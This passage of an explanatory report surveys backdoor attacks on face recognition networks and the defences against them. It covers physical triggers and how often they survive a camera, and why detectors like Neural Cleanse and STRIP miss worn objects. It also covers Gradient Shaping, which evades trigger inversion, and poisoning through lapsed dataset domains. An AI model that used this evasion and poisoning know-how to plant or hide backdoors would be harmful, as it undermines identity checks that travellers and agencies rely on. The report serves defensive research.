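- someone squeezed it, so that the light fell unevenly on its surface

The researchers conclude that the network needed both clean edges and large beige areas. Pasquini and Böhme's square did not depend on its outer part in this way. A plain note gives a network little to learn besides its outline and colour, whereas the optimised square had a detailed interior. A trigger's weak points therefore depend on its design, and someone who knows them can avoid covering them when holding it.

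### Printed patterns for the face detector

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the face detector. Le Roux and colleagues tested two such backdoors with triggers printed on white paper.

One attack makes the detector report a printed pattern as a face, and the rest of the system then processes the pattern as if it were a person. If an insider enrols with the pattern and an attacker later shows the same one, the system compares two images of the same pattern. The survival rate was above 95%.

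The 95% rate for the printed patterns is higher than in the digital tests of one complete system, where triggers of this kind had survival rates of 32.5–71.8%, mainly because the liveness detector stopped many of them. The researchers don't explain why the printed patterns did better. A high rate is plausible because the detector only has to find the pattern, and the two copies look nearly identical. But the researchers don't say how many attempts the 95% is based on, so it shouldn't be treated as a precise estimate.

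The other backdoor makes the detector put the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places, so the software rotates and crops the face wrongly. In front of the camera, the detector flickered between the correct positions and the false ones. The result was so unstable that the researchers did not calculate a survival rate. In digital tests of the detector alone, the same kind of backdoor had worked on up to 99.6% of faces.

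### How well laboratory results predict success at a camera

Triggers that worked almost perfectly on digital images have performed very differently in front of a camera. The sticky note's success rate fell from 100% to about 70% or 20%, depending on the day, and the false-landmark trigger became too unstable to measure. A high digital success rate shows that the network has learned the trigger, but it is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed unless the test pictures vary as much as real ones do.

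Results from real photographs are more useful, but the samples are small. If a trigger worked for all ten of ten randomly chosen people, it could still work for as few as 74% of people in general, at the 95% confidence level. Taking more photographs of the same ten people doesn't reduce that uncertainty. For the sticky note, a 70% success rate across 50 independent pairs would be consistent with a true rate of about 56% to 81%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same ten faces appear in many of the pairs.

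The samples are small, but the drop from 70% to 20% between days and the gap between ordinary and varied training in Xue and colleagues' experiment are both too large to be easily explained by chance. These results indicate that physical triggers can work and that a change of conditions can make them fail. There is too little data to estimate the success rate for a new person, camera and day.

Even a 20% success rate could be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the attacker made five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 67%. But attempts made a few seconds apart share the same light, camera and enrolment photo, so if one fails, the next will probably fail too.

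## Detecting and removing a backdoor

A developer who trains a face recognition network can search the training images for poisoned ones. A customer who buys a finished network usually lacks those images but can examine the network. An operator who can do neither can still check each incoming photograph before acting on the network's result. Researchers have built defences for all three situations, and most rely on a measurable difference between pictures with the trigger and pictures without it.

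### Searching the training images

Spectral Signatures, a method from 2018, looks for pictures that don't fit in with the others under the same name. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the pictures labelled with one person's name and records the features r that the network computes for each. The defender then finds the average r̄ of those features and the direction v in which they vary most. Each picture gets a score:

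score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

After doing this for every name, the defender discards the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose that a trigger shifts a picture's features by 5 units along v, and ignore all other variation. If poisoned pictures make up 10% of those under a name, they shift the average by 0.5 units along v. A clean picture is then 0.5 units from the average and scores 0.25, while a poisoned one is 4.5 units away and scores 20.25. But if poisoned pictures make up 77%, the average is much closer to them. They score only 1.3 while the clean pictures score 14.8, so the defender removes the clean ones.

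Activation Clustering, also from 2018, uses similar features but sorts the pictures under each name into two groups. A common rule is to distrust the smaller group, which again assumes that most of the pictures are clean.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the network

Trigger inversion works backward from a finished network to a pattern that could be its trigger. In Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, the defender picks one person on the network's list and searches for a small change that makes the network give that person's name to any clean photograph. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* gives the search in this form:

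b̂ = the b that minimises the average of L(F(x + b), t) + λ₁ · TV(b) + λ₂ · ‖b‖₁

Here x is a clean photograph, b the added pattern and t the person's name. The first term is large when the network gives a name other than t. TV(b) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours patterns with few edges. ‖b‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it favours small changes. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these last two terms count. Without the TV term, the search is equivalent to the one in Neural Cleanse.

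The defender repeats the search for every name and compares the results. Turning everyone into an ordinary person on the list should take a large change, because it has to override most of the face. For a backdoor's target, a change about the size of the trigger may be enough. An invented network with seven names might need patterns of these sizes, in pixels:

60, 380, 400, 420, 440, 450, 470

The median is 420, and the median distance from it is 30. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard statistical correction, which gives 44.5. The first name is 360 pixels below the median, so its anomaly score is 360 / 44.5 = 8.1. A score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, and no other name scores above 1.2.

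Running a separate search for each name is slow when a network recognizes thousands of people. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called K-Arm that spends most of its time on the names whose patterns are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner.

### Testing incoming photographs

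STRIP, from 2019, checks photographs while the system is in use. It blends each incoming picture with random clean ones and records the network's prediction for each blend. An ordinary face mixed with other faces should produce uncertain predictions that vary from blend to blend. If a trigger stays visible in the blends, the network keeps identifying them as the target.

STRIP measures this uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p that the network gives each person. If a blend produces probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four people, its entropy is 1.28. If the network gives the target 0.98 and divides the remaining 0.02 equally among nine others, the entropy is 0.14. Photographs whose blends have unusually low entropy go to a human reviewer or get rejected.

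### Four defences against triggers that people wear

Wenger and colleagues tested all four methods on their networks with physical triggers other than the earrings. Earlier tests had used only digital triggers. The Neural Cleanse column gives the share of backdoored networks detected, and the other columns give the share of poisoned pictures caught.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
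|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

The researchers trained one network for each of ten targets, so Neural Cleanse apparently found 10 backdoors out of 60. Retraining without the pictures Spectral Signatures caught lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.

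Activation Clustering assumes that a trigger and an ordinary face activate different neurons. Wenger and colleagues found that the two sets of neurons overlapped heavily, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86. They suggest that the network already has features that respond to real objects such as sunglasses, whereas a square of digital noise is unlike anything in a clean photograph. STRIP also failed, because it assumes that the trigger will stay visible when the image is blended with a second face. Bright digital patterns do, but a tattoo or a bandana fades.

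For the other two methods, the paper gives only the general explanation that physical triggers don't change a network's internal behaviour enough. Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger is small, which would explain its failure on the bandana but not on the tattoos. They were small too, and it found none of them.

The high poisoning rate may also have contributed to the poor results. More than three-quarters of the pictures under the target's name were poisoned, and at that rate Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering can flag the clean pictures instead. Activation Clustering had a false positive rate of 58–74%. If that is the share of clean pictures it flagged, a clean picture was more likely to be flagged than a poisoned one. Spectral Signatures flagged 41–45% of the poisoned pictures whatever the trigger object, and a defender who discarded about that share of pictures at random would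 have done as well. These two results therefore don't establish that the methods would miss a physical trigger that an attacker planted with only a few pictures.

### How a trigger's tolerance affects the defence

If a trigger stops working when it moves or shrinks slightly, a defender can disable it without knowing what it is. In Li and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, randomly shrinking and shifting the pictures disabled the trigger unless the attacker had varied it in training. On faces, the defender would have to shrink and shift the picture after the software has cropped and straightened it, because cropping and straightening would undo an earlier shift.

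Mirroring is another simple option, because a mirrored face is still easy to recognise. But developers often mirror training pictures at random, as Le Roux and colleagues did for their feature extractors, so the network may already have learned the trigger on both sides of the face.

Trigger inversion, by contrast, is more likely to succeed when the backdoor tolerates changes to its trigger. The search moves in small steps, each guided by how the network's output changes. When many variations of the trigger work, the search has a larger region to find. A trigger that works only as one exact pattern is easier to miss, because the output may not change noticeably even when the search is close to it.

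Reese and colleagues include a theorem that supports this. It concerns the distance d between the task a clean network performs and the task a backdoored one performs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger distance should make the backdoor easier to detect. In the special case where the trigger never occurs naturally, their upper and lower limits meet at:

d = βP / (1 + βP)

P is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger works when added, and β describes how heavily the backdoor training emphasised inputs with the trigger. A more tolerant trigger raises P. With β at 0.1, raising P from 0.3 to 0.9 increases d from about 0.03 to 0.08.

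Indiana University researchers in the same programme found that a network's output usually changes slowly near the trigger, which helps inversion because it leaves a broad region to find. They then developed Gradient Shaping, which alters this property and produced backdoors that still worked but escaped inversion. Given how inversion searches, this implies that the network's response to the trigger has to become narrower.

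A backdoor that responds only to a narrow range of trigger appearances leaves an attacker little room for error in distance, angle and light. A backdoor that is hard to reconstruct for this reason may therefore also be hard to activate with a real object in front of a camera. No study has measured this trade-off on faces.

A backdoor that tolerates changes to its trigger can still escape detection. Wenger and colleagues found that many other accessories activated the bandana backdoor, yet Neural Cleanse missed it in every network. Even if the search finds such a trigger, the final comparison may miss it, because it flags unusually small patterns and a bandana covers much of the face.

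Tolerance also affects STRIP, which more easily catches triggers that still work when faded. If STRIP mixes two pictures equally, the trigger appears at half its normal opacity. In the opacity experiments on CIFAR-10, triggers stopped working at roughly half their training opacity, so a solid trigger could easily either work or fail in a STRIP blend.

### Matching a reconstruction to a real object

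A pattern recovered by inversion often looks like coloured noise, so a guard can't use it to know what to look for. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* adds a second stage that compares the pattern with pictures of real accessories. For each accessory, the software finds the position and size that best match the pattern, pastes the accessory onto clean photographs at that position and size, and counts how often the network identifies the face as the suspected target.

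The researchers planted backdoors in 50 identity classifiers, using sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches as triggers. The defender had 50 similar accessories, none identical to the attacker's. The table shows how often the top five candidates included one of the right type and colour. The brute-force method tries every accessory at many positions and sizes without reconstructing anything first.

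| Test | With the TV term | Without the TV term | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, 50 candidates | 74% | 66% | 56% |
| One trigger, 151 candidates | 68% | 60% | 38% |
| Two triggers needed together | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The reconstruction helps most when there are many candidates, because it rules out most of them. The last row is based on only ten networks. Even in those networks, the accessories the full method chose activated the backdoor on 89% of photographs on average, so it was finding combinations that worked even though the attacker hadn't planned them.

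Deciding whether a network had a backdoor was harder. In a test on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, the method flagged half of the clean ones. The published detection rate for the backdoored networks is 94%, which is impossible with ten networks, but the rate was evidently high. The researchers suggest that the clean networks had picked up accidental triggers. Even if that is true, a customer looking for planted backdoors would get many false alarms. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a planted backdoor, the method would correctly flag about 9 of them, along with 495 clean ones. All the accessories in these tests were digital, so it is also unclear how well the search would identify a trigger learned from photographs of real objects.

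### Asking other AI systems to inspect the photographs

*From Detection to Correction*, released in August 2025, uses vision-language models, which can answer written questions about an image. The researchers asked five commercial models to look for stickers, unnatural makeup, inserted accessories, noise and other signs of tampering. If at least three flagged an image, they treated it as poisoned.

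The test used 100 pictures each from PubFig and Labeled Faces in the Wild, which are collections of faces, and from CIFAR-10. The models' combined vote caught all 37 poisoned pictures, but it also flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures in PubFig, 1 of 83 in Labeled Faces in the Wild and 2 of 90 in CIFAR-10. The vote was no better than its best member, GPT-4.1, which made no mistakes on either set of faces. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, missed 3 of the 10 poisoned PubFig pictures and flagged almost half of the clean ones.

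This approach doesn't depend on how the face recognition network responds to the trigger, which is an advantage over the methods that failed on physical objects. But the poisoned pictures had been digitally altered, and the models were asked to look for signs of alteration, which real sunglasses don't leave. A system that treated all glasses and makeup as suspicious would stop a large share of ordinary travellers. An operator would also have to send face photographs to several outside companies.

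The second half of the method tries to repair flagged pictures. It repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to lower the loss for the correct name:

x ← x − α · sign(∇L(F(x), y))

Here y is the person's true name, α is the step size and ∇L is how much the loss changes with each pixel. After 200 steps, a classifier trained only on clean pictures gave the correct name every time.

That 100% is weak evidence that the procedure removes the trigger. The procedure is a standard way of making adversarial examples, and given enough freedom it can push almost any picture toward almost any name, so a network can give the right name even if the trigger is still there. It had a lot of freedom here, since it could change each pixel by up to 55% of the full brightness range in PubFig and 66% in Labeled Faces in the Wild.

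The repair also needs the picture's true label, which the defender may not have. In a poison-label attack, the label on the training picture is false, so the repair would push the picture toward the attacker's target. At a gate, the only name available is the one the traveller claims, and pushing an impostor's photograph toward that name would create the false match the system should prevent. A defender who already has a classifier trained on clean data could use that classifier instead.

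### Defences for feature extractors

The four methods in Wenger and colleagues' study, the accessory search and the repair of flagged pictures were all tested on classifiers. Neural Cleanse searches through a list of names, which a feature extractor no longer has after training. A defender could instead look for a pattern that makes different people's embeddings similar, but some patterns, such as the printed mask described earlier, do that even in clean networks.

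Unnervik developed a defence called model pairing against one-to-one backdoors in extractors. It sends each face through two networks and uses a linear formula to translate the first network's embedding into the second's coordinates. If neither network has a backdoor, the translated embedding should lie close to the second network's own. If one of them has a backdoor and the face carries the trigger, the two embeddings should be far apart.

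Le Roux and colleagues expect model pairing to work on all-to-one backdoors as well, but did not test this. They point out that it requires running several networks in parallel, which takes more computing power, and that at least one must be known to be clean, which may be hard to guarantee. Two networks with different backdoors should still disagree, so the main danger is that two suppliers trained on the same poisoned data.

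Their own defence, early identity pruning, works during training. They had noticed that an extractor trained from scratch learns to match faces with the trigger sooner than it learns ordinary people. The defence removes whichever names the network learns first:

1. Train normally for 500 batches, recording how often the network gives the right answer for each person.
2. Remove the person with the highest accuracy, along with every picture under that name.
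3. Reset the records and repeat after every 500 batches until ten people are gone.
4. Finish training on the remaining pictures.

(The published pseudocode selects the person with the lowest accuracy, but the accompanying text makes clear that it should be the highest.)

In all five architectures tested, the attack success rate fell to zero within 3,000 batches. Nine of the ten people removed had no part in the backdoor, but this did little harm, since the training set has about 85,000 people and the finished extractors were about as accurate as clean ones. With batches of 1,024 pictures, all ten removals happen within the first pass through the data.

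The defence depends on the poisoned pictures sharing one name. When Le Roux and colleagues shuffled the names instead, they still got an all-to-one backdoor, but the defence would have had no single name to remove. They did not test the defence in this case. The defence is also unlikely to help a developer who starts from an already trained extractor, as Le Roux and colleagues did when they planted their backdoors, because such a network already recognises most people well and the target no longer stands out.

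They also recommend training on many people and limiting the number of pictures of each. Their poison-label attack on MobileFaceNet failed with about 580 poisoned pictures under one name, so a limit of 500 per person would probably have stopped it. Shuffled names would get around this limit too.

A face quality check, which some systems use to reject blurred or badly lit pictures, offered less protection. In a test with three triggers planted in an extractor, between 70% and 90% of the trigger pictures passed. This is unsurprising, since a picture of a trigger can be sharp and evenly lit.

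### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The largest body of evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and described in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Competing teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on networks the teams had not seen. The tasks included image classification, object detection, language and cybersecurity, but not face comparison.

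Weight analysis and trigger inversion became the two dominant approaches. Weight analysis checks a network's weights for statistical oddities without running the network on any images. It is fast, but works best on small networks and needs clean and backdoored examples for comparison. Trigger inversion is slower, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly for larger networks.

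In the first four rounds of image classification, the best inversion methods had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These are good results, but many detectors were tuned to the details of a particular round. They were sensitive to changes in training settings and trigger type, and adapting them to a new kind of task took a lot of extra work.

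False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. Clean networks often learn shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, and an attacker may be able to exploit these too. Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural trojans from planted backdoors by checking whether a reconstructed trigger uses only the features that normally distinguish two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, a pattern that turns one into the other by changing the nose is probably natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

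Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. In a test on traffic-sign classifiers, deleting some of the weights left the attack success rate at 24% and lowered clean accuracy to 71%. The same treatment lowered the accuracy of networks without a backdoor to 51%. A more elaborate method, which corrects the network's internal signals for each picture, left a success rate of 7% and a clean accuracy of at least 96%. But it needed 300 reference pictures and a set of example networks to learn from, half of them with backdoors. When the reference pictures came from a different source, the attack succeeded noticeably more often.

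Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. A low attack success rate after treatment shows that the tested trigger no longer works well. But *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* suggests that other patterns may still activate the backdoor.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers have tested most defences only against attacks that were not designed to evade them. TrojAI hid its test networks from the teams, which is a fairer test than letting researchers choose their own, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the programme explored advanced ones only to a limited extent. Gradient Shaping, the clearest example of an attack designed to evade a defence, defeated the kind of inversion that had done best in the competition. The published tests of early identity pruning and of the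 vision-language vote did not include an attacker who knew about the defence.

An attacker could also settle for a backdoor that works less often. TrojAI's evaluators tested existing detectors on language networks whose backdoors had lower success rates than the competition had required. On a question-answering task, the detectors did almost as well as before, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. On larger language models, four detectors that had been perfect in the competition varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. That test used only 12 backdoored models, and nobody has repeated it on face recognition.

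## What the findings mean for border and identity systems

In the studies described so far, researchers planted backdoors in their own test networks and tried them on public photographs or on volunteers in front of ordinary cameras. Whether the results apply at passport control depends on how border agencies take photographs, which photographs their software compares and where the networks come from.

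### Face recognition at borders in late 2026

The EU's Entry/Exit System registers non-EU nationals who visit for up to 90 days in any 180-day period. It replaces passport stamps with a digital record that includes a facial image and fingerprints. eu-LISA, the EU agency for large-scale IT systems, developed and runs the central system. According to the Council of the EU, the system launched on 12 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026), it became fully operational on 10 April 2026 at all the EU's external border crossing points except those of Cyprus and Ireland. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reports more than 145 million recorded entries and exits.

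In practice, biometric checks under the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) have gaps. In August, Macdonald (2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*) reported that authorities were having to switch the system off when it was overwhelmed, which prevented them from collecting passengers' biometrics. A month later, Liang (2026, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*) reported that officials had informally allowed nine countries to delay full checks indefinitely.

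Some crossing points have self-service machines where travellers provide documents, a facial image and fingerprints, according to a Faro Airport leaflet (2024). A border guard then verifies the information, asks questions if necessary and decides whether to let the person in.

The United States photographs travellers under a rule from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), which took effect on 26 December 2025. The rule allows Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that runs the border, to photograph all foreign nationals when they enter or leave. For a flight, the process is roughly this:

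1. CBP uses advance passenger information to find out who should be on board.
2. It collects photographs of those people from passport, visa and immigration applications and from earlier border inspections, and turns them into a gallery of templates (embeddings).
3. A camera photographs each traveller, and the software compares the new picture with the gallery for that flight.
4. If nothing matches, an officer or airline employee checks the traveller's documents by hand. CBP can also take fingerprints.

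For arrivals, a match also brings up the traveller's record, so the officer doesn't have to scan the passport. By the time DHS published the rule, CBP had fully introduced face comparison for people arriving by commercial flight, by sea and on foot. The rollout for departures was less complete, and DHS expected to need another three to five years to cover all commercial airports and seaports. By mid-2026, according to the National Law Review, CBP had the equipment at a substantial percentage of international departure gates.

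Travelers in cars are harder to screen. In Nextgov's *Biometrics are now a ‘bedrock’ of traveler identification, CBP official says* (2026), a CBP official said the agency could not yet photograph people in vehicle lanes without holding up trade. In October, McConvey (2026) still listed vehicle screening as one of the obstacles, in *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system*.

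Agencies are also moving toward photographs they control less closely. *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* (Kimery, October 2026) describes a trial of cameras that people walk past. *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all* (Burt, 2026) reports similar ambitions at UK airports. CBP is also extending Mobile Passport Control, a phone app, from airports to pedestrians at land crossings, and hopes to extend it to vehicles.

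Remote identity proofing gives the traveller or customer even more control. Someone opening a bank account, for example, photographs an identity document and their own face at home, and software compares the two.

### Where poisoned pictures could enter

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses with a label for each, and everyone who uses one downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could buy a website's domain name after it lapses and put different pictures at the old addresses. People who download the dataset after that get pictures its compilers never saw.

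Three of the datasets examined consist of faces, each labelled with one person's name. The table shows the share of pictures on expired domains in 2022 and the share that a buyer could control by spending $1,000 on domain names. The last column gives that second share as a number of pictures.

| Dataset | Released | Size | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
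| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 |

All three shares are well above 0.05%, a poisoning rate at which Le Roux and colleagues could still plant an all-to-one backdoor. But the pictures they poisoned all carried one person's name, and someone who buys a domain can't change the labels. In VGG Face, 4,400 pictures spread over 2,622 people would average fewer than two per person, although one website may have hosted many photographs of the same celebrity. Le Roux and colleagues also planted an all-to-one backdoor with shuffled names, which is closer to what the buyer of a lapsed domain would get, but they poisoned 5% of the pictures and didn't test how far the rate could fall.

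Carlini and colleagues also checked whether people still download these old lists. They bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests for a year, without serving any images. PubFig had at least 15 downloads a month, FaceScrub 7 and VGG Face 3.

Cryptographic hashes can expose a swapped picture, because a hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering the file changes the code. The maintainers of FaceScrub and PubFig publish hashes, but nearly all the download programs for those datasets ignored them. However, strict checking also rejects pictures that a website has harmlessly resized or recompressed.

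These datasets are small and old by current standards, so a commercial supplier is unlikely to depend on them. Le Roux and colleagues trained on MS1MV2, which they obtained as a ready-made package through a software library. Lapsed domains can't affect such a package, but whoever hosts a copy could alter it.

### Suppliers, downloaded networks and retraining

Border agencies mostly buy their networks. DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial viewer of the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI systems, lists the Japanese company NEC as Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) outside vendor for Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to identify people. CBP owns and operates the matching models, and ICE sees the results but did not train, test or evaluate the models. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, the systems that handle a scan at a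 roadside stop also handle border screening, so a backdoor in them could affect both. None of this suggests that anything is wrong with NEC's software.

Buyers often know little about how suppliers trained their networks. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 19% of the department's AI projects reported complete or widely available internal documentation of, for example, training and evaluation data. DHS had developed 5% of the projects entirely in-house. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so the figures for face recognition could be higher or lower.

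A supplier may have retrained a network it downloaded, and a backdoor can survive retraining. The face detector and the liveness detector may come from other companies. Le Roux and colleagues found that one backdoored component can be enough to compromise the whole system, so a buyer who checks only the matching network could miss a backdoor in either of the other two.

A backdoor could also enter through retraining on photographs taken at the border. Biometric Update points out that the DHS inventory includes systems that use operational data to assess and refine identity matching, and that some descriptions leave unclear whether this involves training. If an agency did retrain on these photographs, a traveller could add poisoned images to the training data by wearing the trigger.

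This route looks weak, though. The traveller's photographs would normally carry the traveller's own name, which makes this a clean-label attack, and Le Roux and colleagues' patch trigger mostly failed in clean-label attacks. Even with false labels, about 580 poisoned pictures were too few, and a daily commuter would need more than a year and a half to supply that many. An agency that retrained on a much smaller set might be easier to attack.

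### Evidence of real attacks

When Carlini and colleagues published their study in 2023, they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They also checked whether anyone had used the attack they described, by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures, they found one such domain with more than ten pictures, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, which is more than a hundred times larger. The search did not cover the three face datasets, and it could not have detected a dishonest supplier or an altered network.

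A backdoor in a working border system would be hard to notice from the system's results. The backdoor would leave almost every traveller's result unchanged, and the system would log a false match caused by the trigger as an ordinary match. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that no such backdoor exists.

### How border conditions compare with the experiments

Of the triggers that worked well on real people, a border guard would be most likely to make a traveller take off sunglasses and bandanas. A sticky note held beside the face would attract attention immediately. A guard would have no obvious reason to object to a temporary tattoo. Small facial tattoos worked well in Wenger and colleagues' trial, but only on identity classifiers already trained to recognise the wearers. Makeup would also pass, but the tests of makeup triggers were digital.

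The conditions that make a border photograph good for recognition could also help a backdoor trigger work. At a desk or machine, the traveller faces the camera at a set distance in even light. Xue and colleagues' triggers usually worked in simple conditions like these, and usually failed in difficult ones unless training had included varied versions of the triggers. An agency that standardises its cameras and lighting therefore removes some of the variation in a trigger's appearance that would otherwise make an attack fail.

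How well a trigger works depends on which two pictures the software compares. If a traveller enrols at one machine and returns to a similar one, the trigger may look much the same in both pictures. A passport photograph, however, may be years old and comes from a different camera. The sticky-note trigger lost most of its success when the two pictures came from different days, and it would probably do at least as badly in a comparison with a passport photograph.

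An all-to-one backdoor also needs an insider who enrols with the trigger. In the Entry/Exit System, that person would have to get the trigger past a border guard and be willing to leave fingerprints. CBP's galleries can include passport and visa application photographs, which some applicants supply themselves, so the trigger could be added digitally. But an attacker who can submit a doctored photograph could submit a face morph instead, which doesn't require anyone to sabotage a network.

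The US galleries add another obstacle because they contain only the people expected on a particular flight or voyage. The accomplice would have to travel on the insider's booking. The trigger would not work on any other flight unless someone in that gallery had also enrolled with it.

The table applies the experimental results to four settings. These are inferences, as none of the experiments took place in such a setting.

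| Setting | What makes an attack harder | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed desk | An officer sees the traveller and can have objects removed | Steady light, distance and angle |
| Self-service machine | A guard checks the result afterwards | The same steady conditions, with less attention to each face |
| Walk-through camera | Light, distance and angle change as the person moves | Hats and glasses are more likely to stay on |
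| Phone at home | Liveness checks and checks for a fake camera feed | The user chooses the lighting and can try again |

Remote checks deserve the most concern because an attacker can bypass the camera and feed a digital picture or video straight into the software, which is called an injection attack. Someone with a backdoor would then avoid most of the difficulties that a real camera creates. The trigger could be the exact pattern from the training data, with no blur, tilt or shadow, and it could even be a pattern that nobody could wear, such as a faint wave over the whole face. The near-perfect success rates from digital tests would be a much better guide to such an attack than to one at a passport desk.

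### What official tests measure

The best-known public tests of face recognition are NIST's, which measure false matches and false non-matches. These tests are essential for choosing an accurate network, but they can't reveal a well-made backdoor.

The test photographs, like those in a customer's own accuracy check, would not normally contain the trigger, so adding another million of the same kind wouldn't help reveal the backdoor.

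Le Roux and colleagues measured false acceptances and false rejections on IJB-B, a public test collection, following NIST's guidelines. In the extractors that trained properly, the trade-off between the two errors was about the same with or without a backdoor.

A trigger that often appears by chance might still raise the measured false match rate, but a rare one would barely change it. If one photograph in 10,000 showed the trigger, even a backdoor that always worked would add only one false match per 100 million comparisons, which would raise a false match rate of one in a million by 1%.

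Presentation attack tests have a similar weakness. Testers show the system printed photographs, screens and masks, and count how many it accepts. Le Roux and colleagues planted backdoors in two liveness detectors and measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector rejects live faces as often as it accepts fakes.

| Liveness detector | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, four backdoored versions | Fakes with the trigger accepted as live |
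|---|---|---|---|
| AENet | 2.8% | 2.0–3.4% | 99.9–100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.5% | 3.4–5.5% | 100% |

Several of the backdoored detectors had lower error rates than the clean one, so a tester who used ordinary fakes would have had no reason to reject them.

In Europe, more companies now have to take such tests. The EU's regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, covers trust service providers, such as companies that issue legally recognised electronic signatures. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified providers have until the end of 2026 to meet biometric testing rules from ETSI, a European standards body. The rules cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the performance of the face matcher.

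Testing these three things can make a backdoor harder to use, especially if it leads to better detection of injected video. But none of these tests is a search for a hidden trigger, so a laboratory could find a backdoor during them only if it happened to show the system the right pattern.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data or of pre-trained components. This covers both poisoned images and downloaded models that have been tampered with, but the article doesn't prescribe a test, and detection methods are still unreliable.

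The duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave existing components of the EU's large border databases, including the Entry/Exit System, until the end of 2030 to comply.

The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Many remote identity checks use face recognition only for this purpose, so their operators may have no duty under Article 15 to guard against poisoning.

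### What a buyer could ask for

A buyer could start by asking where the training pictures came from, who labelled them and which pre-trained networks the supplier used. The same questions apply to the face detector and the liveness detector. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the supplier should be able to show that it checked each downloaded picture against a hash made when the dataset was compiled. This check won't catch pictures that were poisoned before the hash was made. Hashing the finished network would also let the buyer confirm that it is installing the version the laboratory tested.

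The buyer could also ask for the limit on pictures per person that Le Roux and colleagues recommend. The right limit may depend on the size of the dataset. If their attack failed because the poisoned share was only 0.01%, the limit would be about 580 pictures per person in a dataset of 5.8 million pictures, but only 100 in a dataset of one million. If the total number of poisoned pictures matters more, the limit for the smaller dataset would not need to be so low.

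A buyer can also test the network for possible triggers by adding the same object to photographs of different people and counting how many pairs match. Even a backdoor that works only 20% of the time would produce about 20 matches in 100 pairs. The buyer needs to run the same pictures through another supplier's network as a control, because some patterns make clean networks match strangers too.

The trigger experiments suggest starting with solid versions of the objects, since these usually also activate a backdoor trained on a faint trigger, and varying size and position more than opacity. Fifty objects in five positions and four sizes make 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 comparisons with 100 pairs each, which a computer can run quickly. However, the tester has to think of the right object. Such a test could find a backdoor that responds to sunglasses but would probably miss one that responds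 to a particular square of random noise.

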